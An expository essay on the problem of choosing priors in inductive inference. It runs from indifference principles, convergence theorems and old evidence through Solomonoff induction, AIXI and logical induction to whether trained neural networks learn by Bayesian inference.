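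But coherence doesn't pick out those credences, so Jaynesians need further principles, such as the principle of indifference. If we spread credence equally over all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses, we get Anna's credence of 1/2. If we spread it equally over the coin's possible chances of landing heads, from 0 to 1, we get Ben's 11/12.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a credence of 1/3 that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres. Spreading it evenly over the possible areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives 1/5. Jaynes looked for priors that stay the same when we change the units or coordinates, and this method gives 1/2 whether we start with length or area.

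A Jaynesian can reply that Anna and Ben must have different information about the coin. Anna's prior suits someone who knows that the coin is fair, and Ben's suits someone who knows only that it has some fixed chance of landing heads. That seems right, and it is a good reason to criticise Clara, who has no information that supports her rule. But the information about the coin then serves as Howson's extra assumption, and it doesn't come from coherence.

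Laplace's rule also makes it impossible to learn a universal law. Ben's prior credence in *n* heads in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. His credence that the coin will always land heads is therefore zero, and would still be zero after a million heads. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys avoided this by starting with a credence of 1/2 in the law itself and spreading the other half evenly over the possible chances. After ten heads, his credence would be 11/12 in the law and 143/144 in heads on the next toss. Costa accepts the arithmetic but calls the initial 1/2 arbitrary, since no data could have led Jeffreys to it.

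### No free lunch

Computer scientists have proved a similar point about learning programs. Suppose a program sees some messages from a finite set, each correctly labelled as spam or ordinary mail, and must predict the labels of the rest. According to one "no free lunch" theorem, every program gets exactly half of the unseen messages right when its score is averaged over all possible labellings of the whole set, with equal weight on each.

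The proof is short. For any unseen message, half of the labellings that agree with the training data mark it as spam and half don't, so whatever the program predicts is right in half of them. The same is true of a program that deliberately predicts the opposite of what its training data suggest.

Testing learning methods doesn't avoid the theorem. Researchers often choose between methods by trying them on data held back from training, but *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a preference for this practice must itself correspond to some assumption about which problems are likely to arise.

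The usual reply is that our world is nothing like the theorem's average. Giving every labelling equal weight means adopting Anna's prior, on which nothing we have seen is evidence about what we haven't. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure. One way to measure structure is by how much a computer program could compress the labels. For random labels, the chance that any program could save *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), which for 20 bits is less than 1 in 500,000. Nearly all the labellings in the theorem's average therefore have almost no pattern, and a method that does badly on them may still do very well on ordinary mail. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods do beat others when simpler labellings get more weight. The prior in Solomonoff induction also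 gives more weight to simpler possibilities.

This is a good reason not to treat all learning methods as equal in practice, but it doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. We expect the world to have structure because we have found structure in it so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that this reasoning is itself inductive and so circular.

### Whether evidence eventually corrects the prior

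Subjective Bayesians, who accept any coherent prior, can reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose Ben's friend begins with a credence of 0.9 in heads and uses the rule (heads + 9) / (tosses + 10). If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, Ben's credence in heads will be 0.600 and his friend's will be 0.603.

Several theorems generalise this. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under some conditions, a Bayesian must be certain of converging on the truth. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians who give credence zero to the same propositions must be certain that their opinions will merge as they share more and more evidence.

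The theorems don't apply to Anna and Ben, because each gives credence zero to something the other is sure of. Anna is certain that the coin is fair, and after a million heads she would still give heads a credence of 1/2 on the next toss. Ben has spread his credence over infinitely many possible chances of heads, so his credence that the chance is exactly 1/2 is zero. Even where the theorems apply, they don't show how long agreement will take. They also assume countable additivity, which extends the additivity axiom to infinitely many propositions. De Finetti rejected this assumption because in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, each ticket must have a credence of zero, though some ticket is certain to win.

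In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that the theorems reveal a kind of arrogance. Suppose someone wonders whether an endless series of tosses will eventually settle into a repeating pattern. They are open-minded, in the sense that whatever they have seen, some further run of tosses would bring their credence above 1/2 and another would bring it below. We can then build a series that keeps them changing their mind forever by alternating the two kinds of run. Belot showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense, even though a Bayesian must have a credence of zero in ever meeting one.

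Defenders of the theorems reply that a set of series can be large in the topological sense and still be very improbable. They are right, but the improbability comes from the prior whose reliability is in question. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, observes that most of Belot's critics attack his other assumptions and rarely dispute his demand for open-mindedness.

### Starting from the posteriors

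Lin wants to make convergence a requirement instead of hoping to derive it from coherence. Conditionalization connects a person's prior to their posteriors, the credences they have after learning the evidence. Lin compares it to a seesaw because restricting the prior also restricts the posteriors, and vice versa.

For example, suppose a scientist asks whether all ravens are black, and assumes that any exception would turn up eventually. Lin's norm is that the scientist's credence in the true answer should approach 1 as the sample grows, whichever answer is true. Let *p** be the prior credence that all ravens are black, and *pₙ* the prior credence that the *n*th raven will be the first exception. After *n* black ravens, the credence that all are black is

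*p** / (1 − *p₁* − *p₂* − … − *pₙ*).

This approaches 1 only if *p** is greater than zero and all the prior credences add up to 1. Anna, Ben and Clara fail the same test for the hypothesis that the coin will always land heads. Each of them gives it a credence of zero, so they could never come to believe it even if it were true. Jeffreys's prior passes because it gives this hypothesis a credence above zero.

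Lin also uses a 1998 theorem by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about fitting curves to noisy data. They consider step-shaped curves with one step, two, four, eight and so on, and require the statistician's posteriors to converge on the true curve, whatever it is. Given two other standard conditions, the prior credences in these increasingly complex models must then fall faster than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and even faster than 1/*k*! for the *k*th model. This is a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Coherence doesn't require it, and Lin argues that objective Bayesians who favour flat priors are committed to violating it.

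One objection is that nobody will ever have unlimited data. Lin replies that epistemologists often learn from unrealistic cases, such as a brain in a vat. Plausibly, someone with an enormous sample of black ravens should be confident that all ravens are black, and conditionalization turns this into a constraint on the credences they should have before collecting the sample.

The constraint is weak. Suppose Clara gave a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the coin's always landing heads and otherwise kept her rule. She would then satisfy Lin's norm for that question, but after ten heads she would still have a credence of only about 1/12 in another head, and it would take about seventy heads in a row to change her mind. Similarly, the curve-fitting theorem restricts how credences fall in the long run, but a statistician could still favour the tenth model over the nine simpler ones. Convergence alone doesn't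 rule out such priors, though Lin can add other norms that do.

### Old evidence and new hypotheses

Conditionalization also seems to give the wrong answer when scientists invent theories. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This made him more confident in the theory, and rightly so. But the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that someone who already knows E has a credence of 1 in it, so for any hypothesis H,

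Cr(H | E) = Cr(H ∩ E) / Cr(E) = Cr(H).

By this reckoning, Mercury's orbit gave general relativity no support at all.

Some Bayesians reply that Einstein discovered that his theory entailed the old data, and conditionalized on that discovery. But the entailment is a logical truth, so a coherent person would already be certain of it. The reply therefore requires weaker probability axioms.

It also doesn't cover a case from the philosopher John Earman. A student first hears of general relativity by learning that it explains Mercury's orbit, and becomes less confident in Newton's theory. The student never had a lower credence that general relativity entails the orbit, so they can't have conditionalized on that entailment. Their confidence in Newton's theory falls because they now have another theory to consider.

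Something similar would happen if the forager, whose credences favour "paddy straw" over "death cap" by 72 to 1, learned that other mushrooms also have pink spores. One proposal is to keep the ratio between the old hypotheses and add the new one. If the forager gives a third species a weight of 7, the ratio becomes 72 to 1 to 7, and the credence in "paddy straw" falls from 72/73 to 72/80, or 0.9. De Finetti and Savage recommended something close to this, that a person who thinks of a new theory should reassign their credences as if they had considered it from the beginning and conditionalized ever since.

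This is sensible advice, and it also answers Glymour, since Einstein could ask how confident he would have been in relativity if he had thought of it before learning about Mercury's anomalous orbit. But the forager could not get the weight of 7 from the axioms, and first had to think of the third species.

### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi (2013) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that statisticians handle this problem well, but not by conditionalizing. A Bayesian calculation compares the hypotheses in a model with one another, so it can make a statistician almost certain of one even if all of them are false.

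Suppose a statistician considers only two possible values for a coin's chance of heads, 0.4 and 0.7, and gives them equal credence. The coin is actually fair, and it lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.3), or 8/7. After all 500 pairs, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1, and the statistician is practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.4 when it is 0.5.

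Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. If the chance of heads were 0.4, fewer than one in a billion sets of 1,000 tosses would contain 500 heads or more, so the statistician should look for a better model. Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how probable the data are under that hypothesis.

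They give the example of a study by Gelman and colleagues of how income affects voting in American states. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the model's predictions showed that it didn't fit. Gelman and colleagues then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They used Bayesian methods to fit each model, but never calculated the probability that any model was true. After the 2008 election the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again.

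Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that a posterior only shows which of the available hypotheses are less bad than the others, but thinks the checking can be Bayesian too. The statistician with the coin could add every other chance of heads to the model, conditionalize again and end up very close to 0.5. This works once somebody has a better model to add, but Gelman and Shalizi's method can show that a model is wrong before anyone has thought of an alternative. Around 1900, for example, physicists knew of serious problems with Newton's theory but had nothing to put in its place.

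### Local facts

In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher John Norton (2022) blames the whole problem on the search for general rules. He argues that facts about a particular subject justify inductive inferences, and that no rule justifies them everywhere. Marie Curie obtained a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, saw that its crystals looked just like those of barium chloride, and concluded that this was true of radium chloride in general. Her sample was also in Paris, but she didn't conclude that all radium chloride was there. Nineteenth-century chemists had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, but had found no similar pattern in where substances are located.

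Norton's other main example starts with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. The next could be 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2 if they are the first decimal digits of 359/2645. No logic can settle this without more facts. But suppose the numbers are the distances that a falling body covers in successive units of time, as Galileo found, and that the same pattern appears whatever unit of time we choose. Then the total distance must be proportional to some power *p* of the time. The second distance is three times the first, so 2^*p* − 1 = 3 and *p* = 2. The next number is therefore 9. Norton grants that a Bayesian could reach this answer by building the same facts into a prior and the probabilities of the data, but he considers the extra calculation unnecessary.

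That is convincing about Galileo, where the facts leave only one possibility, but with the coin they usually leave several. Suppose the coin came from a box in which one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest are fair. After ten heads, the odds that it has two heads are 1,024 to 999, so the credence in heads on the next toss should be about 0.75. The box's contents justify this answer, but few people could work it out without Bayes' theorem. Norton can accept this, because he allows probabilities wherever facts support them.

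A Humean will ask how anyone knows the facts about crystals, falling bodies or boxes of coins. Other inductions established them, and those relied on further facts. Norton replies that Hume's problem depends on separating an inference from a general rule that is supposed to justify it, so the problem can't arise if there are no such rules. This removes the demand to justify induction as a whole, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know where the chain of facts begins.

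### Conjecture instead of probability

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Karl Popper, rejects the Bayesian picture more completely than Norton does. In his view, people guess at explanations, then use criticism and experiments to eliminate the bad ones. He denies that people derive theories from data or make them more probable by testing them.

Deutsch argues that whatever scientists value in a theory can't be its probability. If it were, and "nuclear fusion powers the sun" had an amount *q* of it, then "nuclear fusion does not power the sun" would have 1 − *q*, although that statement explains nothing. General relativity and the standard model of particle physics contradict each other, so a coherent person has zero credence that both are exactly true, yet together they contain much of what physicists understand about the world.

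A Bayesian can accept both points. They need not claim that scientists should simply collect statements with high credences, since "it will rain or it won't" has a credence of 1 and no scientific interest. Credences are for deciding how far to rely on a theory, and people often have to decide that before experiments have eliminated all but one theory. An engineer, for example, may have to decide while two remaining theories disagree about whether a bridge will hold.

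Deutsch would tell the engineer to use the explanation that has best survived criticism. But the theory that the coin always lands hails has survived the same ten tosses as the theory that it always lands heads. Deutsch would reject the hails theory as a bad explanation, and most people would agree, because it gives no reason for the coin to switch to tails after the tenth toss. But he is then using a preference for good explanations where a Bayesian uses a prior, and Hume would ask the same question about that preference.

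## Whether an ideal inductive reasoner can be specified

Two theories try to supply what coherence leaves out, without relying on facts about any particular subject. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, specifies a prior for predicting any sequence of data. Logical induction, a theory from 2016, instead forbids credences that a trader with limited computing power could keep profiting from.

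### A prior over every program

Solomonoff wrote data as strings of 0s and 1s and treated hypotheses as computer programs that print such strings. Suppose we write a program at random by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with a probability of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs are more likely than long ones. Solomonoff's prior credence in a string x is the probability that the output of a random program begins with x:

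M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. (To avoid double counting, a program counts only as far as the computer has to read it to print x.) After x, the credence that the next bit will be 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

A real computer has infinitely many programs, but an imaginary one with only three shows how this works. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times, and the programs are:

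- "print heads forever", which takes 6 bits
- "print ten heads and then tails forever", which takes 14 bits
- "copy the rest of the input", which takes 4 bits plus one for each toss.

To print ten heads, the third program also needs 14 bits, and it leaves the next toss open. The three weights are 2^(−6), 2^(−14) and 2^(−14), a ratio of 256 to 1 to 1, so the credence in heads on the next toss is

(256 + ½) / 258 ≈ 0.994.

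The second program is the theory that the coin always lands "hails". It fits all ten tosses but gets little weight, because the instructions for counting to ten make it longer.

The main theorem limits how badly this prior can do. Let K be the length of the shortest program for the data's true source, which may be random, like a biased coin. That program is one of the terms in the sum, so M gives any string at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it. Inequalities in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) then imply that the expected squared error, added up over all predictions, is at most about 0.69 × K, however long the sequence is. If K is 100, the total is at most about 69. A 50–50 prediction of something certain to happen has a squared error of 0.5, so in an endless sequence with no randomness the reasoner could make at most 138 predictions that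 bad.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has written that the theory "formally solves the problem of sequence prediction", in a summary reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025).

### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, acts on an environment and receives observations and numerical rewards. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and print observations and rewards, each again weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length. At each step AIXI works out which plan has the highest expected total reward and takes that plan's first action. It then drops every program that the resulting observation or reward contradicts.

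Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers, and only two programs fit what it has seen. In the first, which takes 10 bits, the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever nothing. In the second, which takes 12 bits, the left lever pays 1 and the right lever 3. The weights are 4 to 1, so the credences are 0.8 and 0.2. With one pull left, the right lever has an expected reward of 0.6, and AIXI pulls the left one. With ten pulls left, always pulling the left lever would bring in 10, but trying the right one first and then keeping to the better lever has an expected reward of

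0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2.

AIXI therefore tries the right lever. It needs no separate instruction to explore.

### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. On another computer, "print ten heads and then tails forever" might take 6 bits and "print heads forever" 14 bits. The credence in heads after ten heads would then be 1.5/258, or about 0.006, even lower than Clara's. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue". A gruesome machine can be universal, meaning that it can run any program, so Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to reject it.

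Defenders reply that any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching computers adds at most that length to any program. Reasoners who use different universal computers will therefore almost surely agree in the end. But interpreters can be as long as we like. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for strings of any given length, a suitable choice of computer can spread the credences in almost any way. Solomonoff's theory thus permits practically any predictions for the first million tosses.

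This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so a bad prior wears off. An agent sees only the results of what it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three universal priors that exploit this or related weaknesses:

- The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to a world in which any departure from some chosen policy ends all rewards for good. AIXI then sticks to that policy, however mediocre, unless its expected rewards fall close to zero. It never finds out that departing from it would have been safe.
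- The indifference prior comes from a computer that scrambles the agent's first actions at random, with every scrambling equally likely. An agent that cares only about those steps has no reason to prefer any action to any other.
- The Gödel prior stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

AIXI is still optimal by its own prior in each case.

The strongest recent defence of Solomonoff's approach, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), weights hypotheses by how accessible they are to a particular reasoner, rather than by an absolute measure of simplicity. The computer it uses to define accessibility can look things up in everything the reasoner already has, such as a hard disk and a snapshot of the web. *Hamlet* is long, but it counts as accessible because a short command can fetch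 it. Any programming language that someone has already written down is accessible for the same reason, so the choice of the original computer matters much less.

They prove that another predictor can beat this one only to the extent that its program contains extra information about the data, apart from a constant that depends on the computer. For example, a program that stored the results of twenty evenly matched football games could do better by about 20 bits, one for each result, but nobody could write it before the games except by luck.

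This is a better answer to the gruesome machine than an appeal to simplicity because it explains why people start with "heads" and not "hails", though it doesn't show that they are right to. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their ideal may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. That guarantee is valuable, but it applies to a predictor that no computer can run, and a Humean will notice that the information a reasoner happens to have now plays the same role as Howson's extra assumption.

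### Putnam's diagonal argument

To calculate M(x) exactly, a computer would have to find every program that prints x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed a more fundamental difficulty. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, but his argument applies to any predictor a computer can run.

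If Ben uses Laplace's rule, we can build a sequence that defeats him by working out his credence before each toss and choosing the result he thinks less likely, or tails if he thinks them equally likely. His credence in heads starts at 1/2, so the first toss is tails. It then falls to 1/3, so the second is heads. That brings it back to 1/2, so the third is tails. The sequence alternates forever, and Ben never gives the next result a credence above 1/2.

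Anyone watching would spot the pattern, and Ben could switch to a rule that looks for alternation. But we could then use the new rule to build a sequence that defeats it. A computer that can calculate the rule's predictions can also print that sequence, so no predictor can both run on a computer and learn every pattern that a computer can produce. Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the methods behind practical compression programs learn some complex sequences but not others.

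Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. Its defenders point out that a computer can approximate M(x) by running every program for longer and longer and adding a program's weight when it prints x. The estimate only rises towards the true value. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall, so we never know how close it is to the true value. At some point we have to stop and use the current figure. If a computer could follow our rule for stopping, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

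Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the credences that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than 1. The prior that was supposed to complete Bayesianism is therefore incoherent as it stands, and Neth points out that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments count against it. Rescaling these credences restores coherence. Alternatively, the missing credence can be treated as credence that the sequence ends.

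### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff answer the worry about gruesome machines by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge, and the worry about computability by appealing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both replies. Solomonoff priors converge because they give credence zero to the same things, which their computable approximations need not do. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives credence zero to the endless sequence that defeats it, and another approximation may give that sequence positive credence.

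In the coin example, Jeffreys and Anna both have computable priors, but Jeffreys gives credence 1/2 to the law that the coin always lands heads, and Anna gives it zero. If the law is true, the same evidence will make Jeffreys nearly certain of it while Anna stays at zero. To prevent this, we could require all approximations to give credence zero to the same sequences, but they would then all rule out some computable pattern before seeing any data, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

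A defender might say that an agent's real credences are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only tools for estimating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such credences, since whatever it represents and acts on would seem to be computable.

The dilemma seems to refute the claim that the theory provides a prior that is both objective and usable. It is a weaker objection to using M only as a standard for judging other methods, the "gold standard" Solomonoff had in mind. But that standard varies with the choice of computer, so it can't settle which of two real methods is better.

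### A market in mathematical claims

A logically omniscient reasoner is never uncertain whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to describe good reasoning about such claims.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market for shares that each pay 1 dollar if a particular claim is true. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a program that produces each day's orders. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

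A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed sum. A value is possible if it results from some way of labeling claims true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the statements proved so far. A reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit is a logical inductor. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the rule counts the possible value of shares before their claims are proved. If shares paid out only on a proof, their prices would reflect whether a claim is provable, and shares in a claim that is neither provable nor disprovable would be worthless, as would shares in its negation.

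A surprising amount follows from this one criterion:

- Prices settle down. If a price swung between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- Prices become coherent in the limit. If they didn't, a trader could keep profiting from Dutch books like the one against the commuter.
- The reasoner gets ahead of the proofs. Suppose a simple program prints an endless list of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. If their prices stayed below 0.90, a trader could buy them and wait for the proofs, so the reasoner must learn to trust the list.
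- The reasoner's credence that the nth digit of π is a 7 approaches 0.10 for large n, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better.

The reasoner also learns sensible credences about itself. *Logical Induction* and a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), discuss claims of the form "the price of this claim today is below 0.50". If the price is 0.40, the claim is true and worth buying, and if the price is 0.60, it is false and worth selling, so a logical inductor's prices approach 0.50 over a series of such claims. Its current price for an ordinary claim also comes to match the price it expects to set later.

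### How to build one, and why nobody would

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving a recipe:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scale down any trade that could take a copy's losses past its budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one firm, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b).
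4. On day n, search for prices at which the firm can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The firm's total gains then stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. If any single trader could, the firm that contains it could too, so no trader can.

Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If the firm would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, it would do neither at some price in between. If it would buy even at 1 dollar, the reasoner can charge 1 dollar and the firm can't profit.

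Step 4 searches possible lists of prices by brute force, while the firm takes in more traders every day. The recipe is computable, but *Logical Induction* calls it "ultimately impractical". It wastes resources and has no way to select which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees concern the limit, and we could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues are also unsure whether logical inductors make good use of old evidence, the problem that Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit raised for conditionalization.

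### Where the learning comes from

Solomonoff's reasoner learns because its prior favours short programs, whereas a logical inductor learns because it would be exploitable if it didn't. Avoiding this kind of exploitation requires more than avoiding an ordinary Dutch book. Clara is coherent, so nobody can make an ordinary Dutch book against her, but she isn't a logical inductor. If the daily list also reports tosses of a coin that keeps landing heads, her price for heads keeps falling, and a trader who buys one share before each toss soon gains almost a dollar a day. The trader can limit the risk by giving up after losing 5 dollars.

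In one respect the new ban is weaker than de Finetti's. His bettor may know any logical truth, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe, whereas these traders have limited computing time. This limit also explains how a computable logical inductor can exist despite Putnam's argument. The sequence that defeats it comes up heads on a given day exactly when the inductor's price for heads is below 0.50, which is the self-referring claim again. The inductor's prices approach 0.50, as they would for tosses of a fair coin, and no efficiently computable trader can do better.

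Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor with unlimited time to think would give every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the credence that Solomonoff's prior gives it. The inductor would also give positive credence to a set of sequences to which Solomonoff's prior gives zero. Like Solomonoff's prior, these limiting credences aren't computable.

The logical induction criterion doesn't include a prior, but the algorithm that satisfies it uses something like one. The weights of 2^(−k−b) depend on the order in which we list the traders, and a different order can lead to different prices for a very long time. Logical induction gives a better reason than Solomonoff's theory to expect a good reasoner to learn, because it doesn't have to assume that simple hypotheses are more probable, but it is no better as a guide to what to expect on the next toss.

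### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI acts on and observes its environment, but it isn't part of the environment it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real robot would have to allow for someone reprogramming it. The obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its actions and observations together as one sequence. The paper finds both positive and negative results for the resulting agent, "joint AIXI". Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail.

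Other agents cause a related problem. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses. The theorems about AIXI's performance assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, so they don't apply when two such agents interact.

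### Neural networks and working systems

The most active line of work now connects Solomonoff's theory with neural networks. Suppose we repeatedly pick a source at random from some prior, generate a sequence from it, and train a network to predict the next symbol. The network with the lowest possible average loss would make the same predictions as a Bayesian who started with that prior. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues used this fact to approximate Solomonoff's predictor by training networks on the output of random programs run with a time limit.

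Li and Teng ask how much a network loses by being only nearly optimal. It loses little on average over the sources, but it can lose a great deal on a rare source. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the prior, and after it the network makes 1,000 predictions at 50–50 that the ideal predictor would get right. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the average loss, so training would hardly correct it. But for a fixed sequence that begins that way, it adds 500 to the total squared error. The bound of 0.69 × K therefore doesn't hold for approximations. Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly on unusual tasks, and that developers should add training data for rare tasks that matter.

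*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the claim in its title, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour simple functions even before training. Sterkenburg is sceptical because, for any predictor that runs on a computer, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Calling a language model an approximation therefore tells us nothing unless we fix the machine in advance. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to find out which bias a network has and what data that bias suits. Ebtekar and colleagues partly agree, since they want researchers to study the biases networks have before training. They add that, given the no-free-lunch theorems, training on random programs can't by itself explain good predictions on new inputs.

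Solomonoff's theory has still influenced some working programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes context tree weighting, an efficient method that mixes many simple predictors, as a practical approximation to M. It also mentions the minimum description length principle, by which statisticians choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies compression to abstract puzzles, using a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor. But the theory has had much less direct effect on how developers train large models. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) says that no earlier theory of universal induction leads directly to a practical training objective for neural networks at scale, and tries to provide a better-founded one.

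Logical induction is further from practice. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped engineers could more easily make a system reliable if they could relate its shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well in principle. They offered their algorithm as a first step towards algorithms of this kind, not as a design for a machine.

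## Whether trained networks learn by Bayesian inference

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which compute their output using adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Their developers rarely write down a prior. A critic of Bayesianism can take the networks' success as evidence that a good learner doesn't need Bayesian principles, and a Bayesian can answer that the networks learn to follow those principles anyway. To judge this dispute, we need to separate three claims: that developers design networks to do Bayesian inference, that trained networks behave roughly as if they did it, and that Bayesian theory helped people build them.

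### What training does

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty, called the log loss, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that assigning the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty.

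The penalties for successive tokens add up to −log₂ of the probability the model assigned in advance to the whole text. Bayes' theorem uses that probability to compare hypotheses. When the coin landed heads ten times, Ben, who used Laplace's rule, had a total log loss of about 3.5 bits. Anna, who always said 1/2, had 10 bits, and Clara, who kept expecting tails, had about 25. The referee who compared their rules would rank them in the same order.

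Developers lower the loss by gradient descent, which is very different from conditionalization. The network predicts some text, and a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this many times. A Bayesian learner would instead have a credence in every possible setting of the weights, update all those credences, and average the settings' predictions. Gradient descent ends with one setting. The order of the training text can affect which one, whereas conditionalizing on the same evidence in a different order gives the same credences. So developers did not design ordinary language models to do Bayesian inference.

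The network still has an inductive bias, which depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the path gradient descent takes from them. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses a framework that treats a network's architecture as a prior over predictors, so that training takes longer to reach predictors that are complex relative to that architecture. This describes the bias in Bayesian terms, but nobody chose the architecture by working out such a prior.

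### Learning from a prompt

A trained model can also learn while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt pairs "cheval" with "horse" and "chien" with "dog", and then gives "chat", a good model will continue with "cat" without being told to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022 Xie and colleagues argued that it is implicit Bayesian inference.

The argument starts from the fact that training text comes from many sources, such as dictionaries and football reports, and that a model predicts better if it can tell which kind it is reading. The best possible prediction is

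P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | source, prompt) × P(source | prompt),

where the sum covers every source. The last factor is the posterior credence in each source. Because log loss is proper, a network with the lowest possible expected loss must output exactly this average, even if nothing inside it resembles a list of sources. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that the result holds only with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training. Real networks never meet those conditions, so only experiments can show how close they come.

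Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences whose sources they had designed. In the simplest case, each sequence recorded the tosses of a new coin. They trained one network on coins with a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads, in equal numbers, and another on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. A Bayesian whose prior matched the first set of coins would predict a second head after one head with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and another head after ten heads with probability about 0.8. For the second set, Laplace's rule gives 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten.

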